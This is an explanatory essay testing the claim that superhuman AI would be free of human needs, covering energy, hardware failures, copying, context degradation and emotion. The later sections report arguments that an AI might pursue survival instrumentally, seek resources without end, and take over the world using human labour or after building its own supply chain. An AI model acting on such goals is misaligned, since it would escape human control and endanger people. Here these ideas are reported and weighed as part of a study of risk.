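# The claim that superhuman AI would be unlimited by human needs

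## What the claim says and the distinctions it needs

People have to eat and sleep, they want comfort and company, and they spend much of their lives getting these things. Those who claim that a superhuman AI would be unlimited by human needs argue that a machine would have no such needs, so nothing would limit how much it could think or what it could achieve. The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863, Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines would one day hold supremacy over the earth. He wrote that they would be free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, and would enjoy "the contentment of a spirit that knows no wants".

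A few lines later, Butler says the same machines need feeding, a job he gives to human "patient slaves". Physicians attend the machines when they are out of order. The machines can die, though never in every part at once, and they cannot reproduce without human help. If mankind vanished, Butler adds, they would be at least as badly off as people would be without animals. The letter is partly satirical (it ends with a call to destroy every machine), so it should not be held to strict consistency. Still, this earliest version of the claim already describes machines whose minds want nothing but whose bodies stop working unless somebody tends them.

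In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, Alan Turing imagined a schoolmaster teaching English to a machine. The machine would have no limbs and no wish to smoke and, "not needing to eat", would spend most of its time on games such as chess and Go. Turing expected machine thinking, once started, to overtake human thought before long, since the machines could sharpen their wits on each other and there "would be no question of the machines dying". He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. John Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise...* that the novel contains a version of the 1863 letter. Turing's machine also has an attendant, a mechanic with permission to keep it in running order.

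The mechanism that most people now have in mind comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument does not depend on food or sleep. Good did expect the price to be "exceedingly high". He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and doubted that anyone would put up more than a small fraction of that. He also remarked that low power consumption would be valuable in such a machine.

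### Superintelligence, training and compute

Good's ultraintelligent machine is close to what people now call a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses a stricter definition, under which the system must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work together on a single problem for ten years, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. These definitions cover only performance and leave open what the system needs or wants, so a machine could meet them while using as much electricity as a city.

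A current AI model is a large network of simple calculating units. The connections between the units have strengths, called weights, which are numbers set during training. Developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. When the model is run after training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the computer uses them to calculate each response. Much of the recent gain in capability has come from letting models do more calculation, in intermediate steps, before they answer.

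Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, counted in operations (the word can also mean the chips themselves). A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters often use effective compute, which counts these savings as if they were extra hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Multiplied together, these give 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. The growth in investment depends on someone deciding to spend the money.

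Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. An intelligence explosion happens if the loop runs so fast that capability rises far beyond the human level in a short time. Mathematically, growth "without limit" can be exponential or hyperbolic. In exponential growth, a quantity *x* grows at a constant proportional rate, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*, and stays finite at every date. If the proportional rate rises with *x*, for example d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the growth is hyperbolic, and *x* goes to infinity at a finite time, 1/(*kx*₀), where *x*₀ is the starting value. Genewein and colleagues treat hyperbolic growth as a possible result of self-improvement, but add that in finite systems friction typically slows the growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve.

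### The argument in five steps

None of the writers above asserts the whole of the popular argument. Put together from its usual pieces, it goes like this:

1. Bodily, emotional and social needs hold back human thought and ambition.
2. A superhuman AI has none of these needs.
3. So nothing of that kind holds it back.
4. The one resource it uses is compute, and it can get more compute at will.
5. So it can improve itself without limit.

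The first three steps form a reasonable argument on their own, as long as step 3 keeps the words "of that kind". Without those words the conclusion does not follow, because a system that never sleeps may still run short of electricity or have to wait for the result of an experiment.

Step 4 is a claim about chips, power stations and budgets, and nothing in steps 1 to 3 supports it. It contains two claims, since an AI might be able to get all the compute it wanted and still depend on something else. Even if both are true, step 5 needs a further premise that people rarely state, that more compute keeps producing more capability at a useful rate. Genewein and colleagues regard the rate as an open question. If each equal gain in capability took ten times the effective compute of the last one, tenfold annual growth in effective compute would produce one such gain a year, which is steady rather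 than explosive progress. If capability instead rose in proportion to effective compute, it would also grow tenfold a year.

A machine that could improve itself might not do so. Good recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to be put out of a job. He thought this problem could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself "by acquiring new equipment". He may be right, but his reply assumes that the machine has some motive to improve and that the equipment is available.

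### Needs, constraints and motives

One difficulty is that the word "need" ordinarily covers several things that the argument has to keep apart. Strictly, a need is something a system must keep getting to go on working or existing. A constraint is anything that restricts what a system can do, whether or not the system wants to be rid of it. A motive is a state that steers a system's behaviour towards some outcome, whether or not the system feels anything. In humans, the three tend to occur together. For example, people need sleep, sleeping constrains their work by taking up about a third of the day, and tiredness motivates them to go to bed.

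Even in people, needs, motives and constraints can occur separately. Someone who breathes pure nitrogen badly needs oxygen but may feel no urge to get it, because the urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood. A stamp collector has a strong motive to collect stamps but doesn't need them. Skull size constrains the brain but isn't a motive. An ordinary data centre, like the person breathing nitrogen, has a need without a motive, since it stops without electricity but contains nothing that tries to get any.

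Under these definitions, step 2 is true of food and sleep but false of needs in general, since any computer needs energy to run. The absence of human needs removes only the constraints and motives that came from those needs.

### Three readings of "unlimited"

"Unlimited" can mean that an AI is free of human constraints (the narrow reading), that it works under different and much looser constraints (the loose reading), or that it works under no constraints (the absolute reading).

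The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith carefully states the narrow version of the claim in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He describes the brain as an organ "subject to very specific constraints", and lists cell count, energy, communication speed, signalling frequency, memory capacity, component reliability, and input and output bandwidth. He says that "some or all these constraints do not apply" to some possible systems. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor can run at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second, and light travels about a million times faster. The brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, whereas a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that artificial systems need not tire after hours or degrade after decades.

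Little of this concerns needs. Energy is the only item on Carlsmith's main list that is strictly a need, and computers need it too. The case that machines could think much better than people rests mostly on speed, size and reliability, and it would be nearly as strong if computers had to sleep eight hours a night. Carlsmith also says that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", which describes the distance to a limit and does not deny that one exists.

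Genewein and colleagues explicitly hold the loose reading. They write that many limitations that shape human existence do not apply to AIs "in principle". Operators can move an AI to new hardware, suspend it indefinitely, and copy it along with everything it has learned. But superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because no signal can travel faster than light and some experiments cannot be sped up.

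Even those most alarmed by superintelligence describe it as bound by physics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says "the laws of physics permit" minds that "never need to sleep or eat" and think tens of thousands of times faster than people. The speed estimate rests on a short calculation. Transistors switch at least a billion times a second, while fast neurons fire about a hundred times. If matching one neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in sequence, the machine is still 10,000 times faster, since 10⁹ ÷ 10³ ÷ 10² = 10⁴. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as a rough bound on what is possible. It covers one aspect of thinking and leaves out the machine's power use and the time it would spend waiting for things in the outside world.

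Step 5 of the popular argument needs the absolute reading. None of these authors asserts that reading, and it is the one the technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to when he criticizes the idea of limitless intelligence. The argument therefore starts from good evidence that one list of constraints does not bind machines and concludes that no constraint does.

Rejecting the absolute reading settles little. A system that thought ten thousand times faster than people would still have limits, but it might be far beyond anything they could match. Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of fundamental limits does not easily show whether a superintelligence could, say, cure ageing. In practice, it matters how much the remaining constraints restrict a system and when they start to do so.

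### Two opposite conclusions about motives

People have drawn contrary conclusions about what a machine would want from the same premise, that it has no biological needs. One view is that it would want nothing, as with Butler's spirit in perpetual calm. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo defends this view in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). He argues that to care about its survival, an AI would need a body that has to keep itself going, with parts that depend on one another and on the surroundings, so that failure is always possible. Language models have no such body. Nothing they write helps to hold them together or causes them to fall apart, so on this view they have no stake in what happens.

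The contrary view is that a machine's wants would never end. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, Yudkowsky and Soares start from the human wish for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but stops worrying once there is enough air. The wish for wealth, or for a better world, is harder to satisfy. If an AI has many preferences and only one of them can never be fully satisfied, they argue, it will always have a use for more resources. Their argument does not require the AI to lack bodily wants. A popular version goes further and claims that only bodily wants can be satisfied, so a being without a body would always want more. In the same Quanta Magazine essay, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton reaches a more modest conclusion, that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will pursue survival as an instrumental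 goal, meaning one that helps it reach other goals.

Both inferences go further than the premise supports. A machine without hunger lacks one source of motives, but it may have others, and those may or may not have a stopping point. Turing saw the problem in 1951. His machine chooses its next move by looking up how similar choices turned out, so it needs some idea of a "favourable outcome", without which "it is very difficult to see how to proceed". He proposed to build one in, with two keys for the schoolmaster to press, one representing pleasure and the other pain. Reinforcement learning follows much the same plan. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good likewise assumed that the motive would have to come from the builders. He thought the explosion might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving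 human beings".

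## What machines need in place of food, sleep and a human lifespan

According to step 2 of the popular argument, a superhuman AI has none of the needs that hold people back. The simplest test is to take each of the body's limits in turn and see what a digital system has in its place. Genewein and colleagues provide much of the material for this in a table of six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve: faster input and output, faster internal processing, a larger working memory, independence from any particular computer, perfect copying, and the sharing of learned experience between copies.

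### The body's limits, one by one

A computer runs on electricity instead of food. A healthy adult can live for weeks without eating, but a server stops as soon as the power fails unless batteries or generators take over. Unlike starvation, an outage does little lasting harm, because the model's weights remain stored in a file that an operator can load again when the power returns.

Machines need no equivalent of sleep, since a server works equally well at any hour. It is less clear whether they have an equivalent of fatigue, because models often do worse as a task goes on.

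Slow nerves and a small skull both limit human thinking. More compute can speed up a machine's thinking by running a chain of steps faster or by running more steps side by side. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns from this but still count it as a major advantage, because a brain can do neither. A machine also has no skull to limit its size, but signals take longer to cross a very large machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster at Meta with about 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation. The cluster is too large for one building. The delay between chips is 7 times higher between racks than within a rack, 15 times higher between zones of a building and 30 times higher between buildings. The engineers therefore place together the chips that most urgently need to exchange data.

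Ageing and death affect the chips much more than the model. Chips wear out, but operators can move the model to new ones, perhaps while it is running, and can replace a lost copy from a backup. Turing remarked that there would be no question of the machines dying, which is nearly true of the software but not of the hardware.

A person starts out knowing almost nothing and takes about twenty years to become, say, an engineer, while a new copy of a trained model starts with everything the original had learned.

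### Copying counts for more than staying awake

Someone who gave up sleep would have 24 waking hours a day instead of 16, or 1.5 times as many. A machine that never stops works 168 hours a week, only 4.2 times as many as a person on a 40-hour week. Copying has no such limit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects that the hardware used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that slow responses from the physical world might hold them back. A million copies working nonstop at ten times human speed would put in as many hours as 42 million people on 40-hour weeks. If every copy had to sleep eight hours a night, the figure would still be 28 million.

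Copying a trained model saves just as much on education. A thousand new engineers need about twenty thousand years in total to grow up and study, while a model's developers pay for its training only once. Copies can also pool what they learn later. If they are similar enough, they can directly share the changes to their weights, which people cannot do with their synapses.

Copying an AI's file costs almost nothing, but each running copy occupies chips and uses power. Copies also share the original's mistakes, so a million of them are less varied than a million people. Genewein and colleagues point out a problem with learning from another copy's records, which is that a record of someone else's decisions can lack the causal information a learner needs to make such decisions well. Copies start with the original's training, but in January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter,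 Planned Obsolescence, that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

Genewein and colleagues also report Neil Lawrence's argument that people benefit from the limit on how fast they can take in and give out information, because it forces them to build compact, abstract models of the world and of one another. A machine with a much higher limit may never have to. Training on human writing seems to give AI models at least some of these abstractions, but it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

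### Power, cooling, spare parts and repairs

A large AI system can keep running only if people keep supplying it with electricity, cooling, replacement parts and working network links. Brains need cooling too. About 750 to 1,000 millilitres of blood a minute has to carry 20 watts of heat out of the head, and the blood arrives already at body temperature, so Anders Sandberg calls the margin relatively tight in *Energetics of the brain and AI*.

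Hardware has failed often in recent training runs. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. Hardware accounted for 78% of them. Faults in the chips' fast memory were the most common cause, at 22.9%, followed by faults in devices on the servers' internal connections, at 18.0%. Cooling problems caused only 0.3%, presumably because the operators provide ample cooling.

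At 32,000 GPUs, these failures took up only 3 to 5% of the training time. At 100,000, Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. Training usually requires every chip to work at the same time, so one fault sends the whole cluster back to its last saved state. Restarting took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44%. They divided the cluster into groups of thousands of chips, each with its own complete copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and the group later fetches the current state from the others. This cut the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%. The need to recover from failures grows with the size of the cluster, and better engineering can reduce it, but 20% of the time on 100,000 GPUs is still a large loss.

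A faulty chip can also keep running and produce wrong results without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. At Meta, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through numerical errors, and staff took between several hours and several days to find each faulty server. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values.

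Software can handle some failures by itself. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73% in a separate study of a cluster with 256 GPUs. These figures are too far apart to give a general rate. For the remaining failures, someone has to reset, repair or replace the equipment. *ReviveMoE* (2026) notes that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that the vendor had to repair many of those faults.

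### Whether models tire

Language models do worse as the task or the input gets longer, which is the closest they come to fatigue. Part of this decline occurs because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If an agent (a model that acts in many steps, using tools) gets each step right with probability *r*, and every step has to be right, it completes a task of *H* steps with probability *r*ᴴ. At 99% per step, it finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. In this calculation, the agent is as likely to get the hundredth step right as the first, so the decline doesn't come from anything like getting tired.

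*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models and found that this formula fitted 28 of 36 combinations of model and task better than the alternatives. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links one at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded every time with four links and 27% of the time with sixteen. A finding closer to fatigue was that the accuracy of single steps in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. However, later steps inherit earlier errors, which may explain much of the fall. The models were also old or small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

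Newer models get further before they fail, but *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) still found that the performance of GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 declined sharply as tasks required more steps. The decline also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), agents' scores collapsed on long software tasks but were 0.81 on both short and long document tasks. The evaluation organisation METR relates a model's chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours, or about two working days, are unreliable with its present tasks.

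Long inputs and long tasks are separate problems, but they usually occur together because an agent's notes and search results accumulate in its context, the text it can take into account at once. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four large open models hard web searches. As the context filled up, the models stopped searching without an answer or gave wrong answers that they marked as doubtful, long before the context was full. With GLM-4.7, 58.2% of runs on one benchmark ended this way. Telling the model to keep searching barely reduced the share (57.8%). Summarising the context whenever it passed a set length cut the share to 1.4% and raised accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%, though many more runs then used up their turns without an answer.

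In Mittal's experiments, by contrast, a shorter context made the decline steeper. The most likely explanation is that shortening the context removed working notes, while the other treatment removed mostly a record of dead ends.

Researchers disagree about whether a long input by itself makes a model perform worse. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) concluded that it does, even when the model finds all the relevant information and nothing distracts it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid one fact in up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of other text. With neutral filler, a small Qwen model recalled the fact at least 96% of the time. When the filler was statements of the same form as the fact, many of them contradicting it, accuracy dropped to between 11 and 21%. Liu also questioned the 2025 study's method of masking the filler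 so that the model could not attend to it. Masking lowered the Qwen model's retrieval accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. But Liu's retrieval tests covered only small models, and blank padding did hurt one of them on exam questions. In practice, long inputs rarely consist of neutral filler. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all but one answered less accurately at the greater length.

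Models have a limit that resembles fatigue, but they don't need sleep to recover from it. Because the weights stay fixed, a copy with an empty context works as well as the original did at the start. To continue the original's work, the copy needs a good summary of it.

### Twenty watts against fourteen kilowatts

A server with eight current AI chips, such as Nvidia's DGX B200, has a rated maximum power of about 14,300 watts, which is 715 times the brain's 20 watts. Energy per task is a much more useful comparison than power, because the server does many tasks at once and may finish each of them much sooner than a person would. A server that draws power *P*, takes time *t* over a task and handles *n* tasks at once uses *Pt*/*n* of energy per task.

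Suppose the server handles 100 requests at once and spends two minutes on a task that takes a person two hours (the numbers are only for illustration). Its energy per task is 14,300 watts × 120 seconds ÷ 100, or about 17,000 joules. The person's brain uses 20 watts × 7,200 seconds, or 144,000 joules, about eight times more. The server uses less energy per task than the brain whenever the number of parallel tasks multiplied by the speed advantage exceeds 715. If the server works on a single task and takes as long as the person, it uses 715 times more energy than the brain.

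A full comparison of energy use would include the machine's cooling, failed attempts and a share of its training, as well as the rest of the person's body and the years spent growing up. A brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours before the person starts work.

### The argument that superintelligence needs too much energy

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argue that a superintelligence built from present-day chips would use far more power than any country generates. Their equation is

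*E*(ASI) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

where *E*(brain) is the power of one human brain (they use 12 watts), *f* is how many times less efficient computers are than brains, *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to match, and *s* is the factor by which it has to surpass them.

The estimate depends almost entirely on *f*. Stiefel and Coggan base *f* on the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulates brain tissue in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so it would take 2.7 gigawatts. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than real tissue, so they multiply by that too and get *f* = 2.7 × 10¹³. With *G* at 8 billion people and *s* at 3 (a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's), the machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. If it had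 to beat only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.3 × 10⁸, but Stiefel and Coggan mistakenly use 9 × 10⁸. Correcting the error reduces their results to a quarter, though the one-person machine would still need about 200 times the American capacity.

The main weakness of the estimate is the definition of *f*, the power of the simulated brain divided by the power of the real one. Multiplying *f* by *E*(brain) cancels out the real brain's power and leaves only the power needed to simulate neurons in biological detail, in real time, for 24 billion brains. This estimates the energy needs of superintelligence only if a machine has to compute everything a brain computes to match a brain's thinking. Stiefel and Coggan believe that it does. They allow that a less literal imitation might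 cut the energy by a factor of a thousand, but insist that the machine has to carry out the same amount of computation, and that highly simplified neurons "will certainly not suffice".

Sandberg's essay is a reply to a similar claim by the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who estimated that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts. Sandberg's objection, which applies to both claims, is that anyone who assumes a number of operations per second for the brain and multiplies it by the energy used per operation can get any answer they like. At 25 billionths of a joule per operation, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second, while the median of the estimates that Sandberg cites for the brain is 10¹⁸. The level of detail a simulation needs is just as uncertain. The standard model of a neuron's electrical currents takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond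 of simulated time, while a simpler model that may reproduce the right behaviour takes 13.

He also thinks people and machines may need different amounts of energy for the same mental task. Adding up a thousand numbers can take a person an hour, because human thought handles each number slowly and redundantly, whereas a computer does it almost instantly with a few thousand basic operations. On other tasks, the brain may well use less energy than a computer.

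Events since 2023 favour Sandberg. Today's AI models consist of very simple units, much like those that Stiefel and Coggan rule out. Genewein and colleagues report that such models have constructed a proof about when the equations of fluid flow break down, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The models did this without simulating a neuron. This refutes the idea that advanced reasoning needs as much energy as a simulated brain, though it does not prove that simple units suffice for everything.

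The choice of 8 billion people also inflates the total. Even a machine exactly as efficient as the brain (*f* = 1) would need 288 gigawatts on these assumptions, about a quarter of American capacity. Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence is demanding but involves far fewer people. For 50,000 experts and a tenfold speed-up, the equation gives 6 megawatts times *f*. A one-gigawatt data centre could then meet the definition if it used no more than about 170 times the brain's power for each human-speed mind. Nobody knows the value of *f* for such a system, but it would have to be very large to make the project impossible.

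### Whether brains are near the limit of efficiency

A related dispute concerns how much more energy-efficient than the brain machines could become. Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow at its temperature. Jacob Cannell, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), replies that the brain is close to the best that conventional computing can do. In his view, Yudkowsky treats a synapse as a simple on-off switch, when it does a kind of analogue multiplication that necessarily takes far more energy, and overlooks the energy needed to move signals along the wiring. As further evidence, Cannell notes that brains are still more energy-efficient than chips, even though chipmakers are nearing the end of miniaturisation.

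Sandberg's calculations help explain why the two are so far apart. At the physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, a 20-watt brain could do roughly 10²² irreversible operations a second. The brain is within a factor of about twenty of that limit if each synapse does as much computing as a detailed model of it requires, but about eleven orders of magnitude below it if we count only the roughly one bit of information that a neuron loses each time it fires. The brain's efficiency has no agreed value because no one can yet say which of its physical events are part of its thinking.

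Even if Cannell is entirely right, his argument does not support Stiefel and Coggan's estimate. He describes the efficiency gap between brains and chips as "now not so large", which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 10¹³. His argument also would not limit how intelligent machines could become. One reader replied that a superintelligence could simply "make a brain the size of a factory", and that a single power station could run something very dangerous. Another reported that Cannell had conceded that energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expected it to become a larger part of the cost. The readers' argument is stronger, because a machine can be less efficient than a brain and still do more, just as a jet burns more fuel per mile than a bird but can carry three hundred people across an ocean.

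### Doing without people

The need that the popular argument most often overlooks is human labor. Butler's machines depended on human attendants, and today's depend on people who run power stations, staff chip factories, mine quartz and replace broken servers. Cotra guesses that today's AIs could not keep going without tens of millions of people. Cannell expects people to remain important to the economy long after AI takes over most well-paid intellectual work, because they are such efficient general-purpose robots.

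Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the chips. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient. After that they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

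The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees. In his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), he gives less than a 10% chance of AI no longer needing humans within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. A good part of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not yet useful mainly because their software is poor, in which case better AI would soon make them useful. Lee stresses the hardware. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body works for decades, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days.

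The size of a robot workforce depends heavily on how long each robot lasts. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 20 million after ten more years. That would be in the range of the workforce Cotra has in mind if each robot could replace a person and lasted the whole decade. If each one broke down after a week, most of them would be repairing the others. Lee also expects the last few per cent of each job to be the hardest to automate. For most tasks it is cheaper to fix a specialised robot in place and pay somebody to bring it the parts, and those people are needed at every site, including a particular mine in Chile.

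Machines would also need knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this know-how because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI thinking of killing everyone could not be confident of running its own supply chain until it had tested every part of it, so acting sooner would put its own future at risk.

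In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a possible shortcut in which superintelligent systems convert car factories to make robots and create a robot economy within months, perhaps with coached unskilled workers as an intermediate step. Cotra mentions another, tiny self-replicating machines based on biology, which would bypass existing industry. Both scenarios assume that the superintelligence whose needs are in question already exists, and neither has a working example.

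In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra splits the milestone into stages to make progress easier to measure. Machines reach "adequacy" in an industry when they can produce anything at all without people. Farming has not reached adequacy, even with tractors and combine harvesters, because output would fall to zero if nobody were allowed to work. Machines reach "parity" when removing them would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. She expects AI research to pass all three stages before chip and power production do, because production needs many machines in many places.

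But dependence on human labour does not guarantee human control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while people still did essential physical work for them. The workers might not need much skill. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, ten years or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people would refuse.

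## Whether machines escape emotional and social constraints

The popular argument says that emotional and social needs hold people back, as bodily needs do. Sleep takes hours away from work. Emotions are a harder case because, although they can be a burden, they may also serve functions that a machine without them would have to perform in some other way.

### Emotion as an interrupt

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer programs, unlike people, had no emotions and pursued only one motive at a time. Simon thought programs could have both emotions and many motives, and that emotions followed almost directly from having many motives and little time.

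Simon's theory begins with a mind that can do only a few things at once. He estimates that the brain works on about seven familiar items in a tenth of a second. Memorising one pair of nonsense syllables takes about 30 seconds and leaves room for little else. Such a mind can serve many goals by taking them in turn, but it must be able to stop pursuing each one. In Simon's account, it stops when it reaches the goal, gets close enough, runs out of time, or has tried every method it knows. Signals of need also have to come early. Hunger, for example, has to begin well before starvation, while there is still time to look for food.

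A queue of tasks works badly when one can't wait. A mind in a dangerous world needs a process that monitors for urgent needs almost continuously and a way to interrupt the current task. Simon identified much of what people call emotion with this interruption. Sudden noises, falling stores of food or water, and frightening memories can all trigger it. The interruption is usually useful, as when a trained soldier hears an aircraft approaching. It does harm when a strong stimulus persists and keeps interrupting the response that would deal with it.

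On this account, skill makes people less emotional. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road, while an experienced one rarely has to. It also explains why dealing with other people is so emotional. They are the most active and unpredictable part of anyone's surroundings, so they cause many of the interruptions.

Simon set feelings aside, and his argument applies to any system with several goals, limited attention and surroundings that change quickly. A machine may need interrupts less often than a person, since one copy can keep watch while others work. But Simon also argued that parts which work in parallel and depend heavily on one another need a coordinator, and that the coordinator has to handle tasks one at a time.

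Some current AI agents take new tasks and messages only from a queue. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, ran agents that finish their current turn before moving to the next item. This is fine for writing software but would be a poor design for driving a car. Ordinary processors have had interrupts for decades, so engineers could add one to an agent without giving it anything like fear.

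### Patients who reason well and decide badly

The best-known evidence that people need emotion to make good decisions comes from neurology. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Their IQ, memory, language and attention were normal, and they could solve the logic problems psychologists usually set. Yet they had trouble planning a working day, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and often lost money and social standing. They also showed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio found no other impairment that could explain the bad decisions, so he proposed that the loss of emotion was responsible.

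His explanation is that the brain links each kind of situation with the emotion that accompanied it in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the brain re-creates that emotion's bodily state, and this "somatic marker" flags an option as good or bad before any careful analysis. Without markers, the options look roughly equal, and the person has to work through the consequences by logic alone. That takes a long time because, for example, ten options at each of six steps give a million sequences to compare.

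Damasio and his colleagues tested the idea with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, a player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card and two pay $50, but all four also impose losses. Under the payoffs in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, ten cards from a $100 deck bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250, while ten from a $50 deck bring in $500 and cost $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, whereas the patients preferred the $100 decks throughout. Damasio's group also claimed that healthy players' bodies reacted to the bad decks before the players knew enough to avoid them.

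That last claim has attracted the most criticism. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated part of the experiment and argued that players consciously know which decks are good much earlier than Damasio's group had thought. If so, that knowledge could explain their choices without bodily signals. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the new experiment had included no patients and had not measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat.

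Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured players' skin conductance and, after every ten cards, asked them what they knew. The players did well, but their skin conductance before a draw did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. Most had partial knowledge of the decks from about the twentieth card. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* used a task whose odds changed as people played, and its results did not support the hypothesis either.

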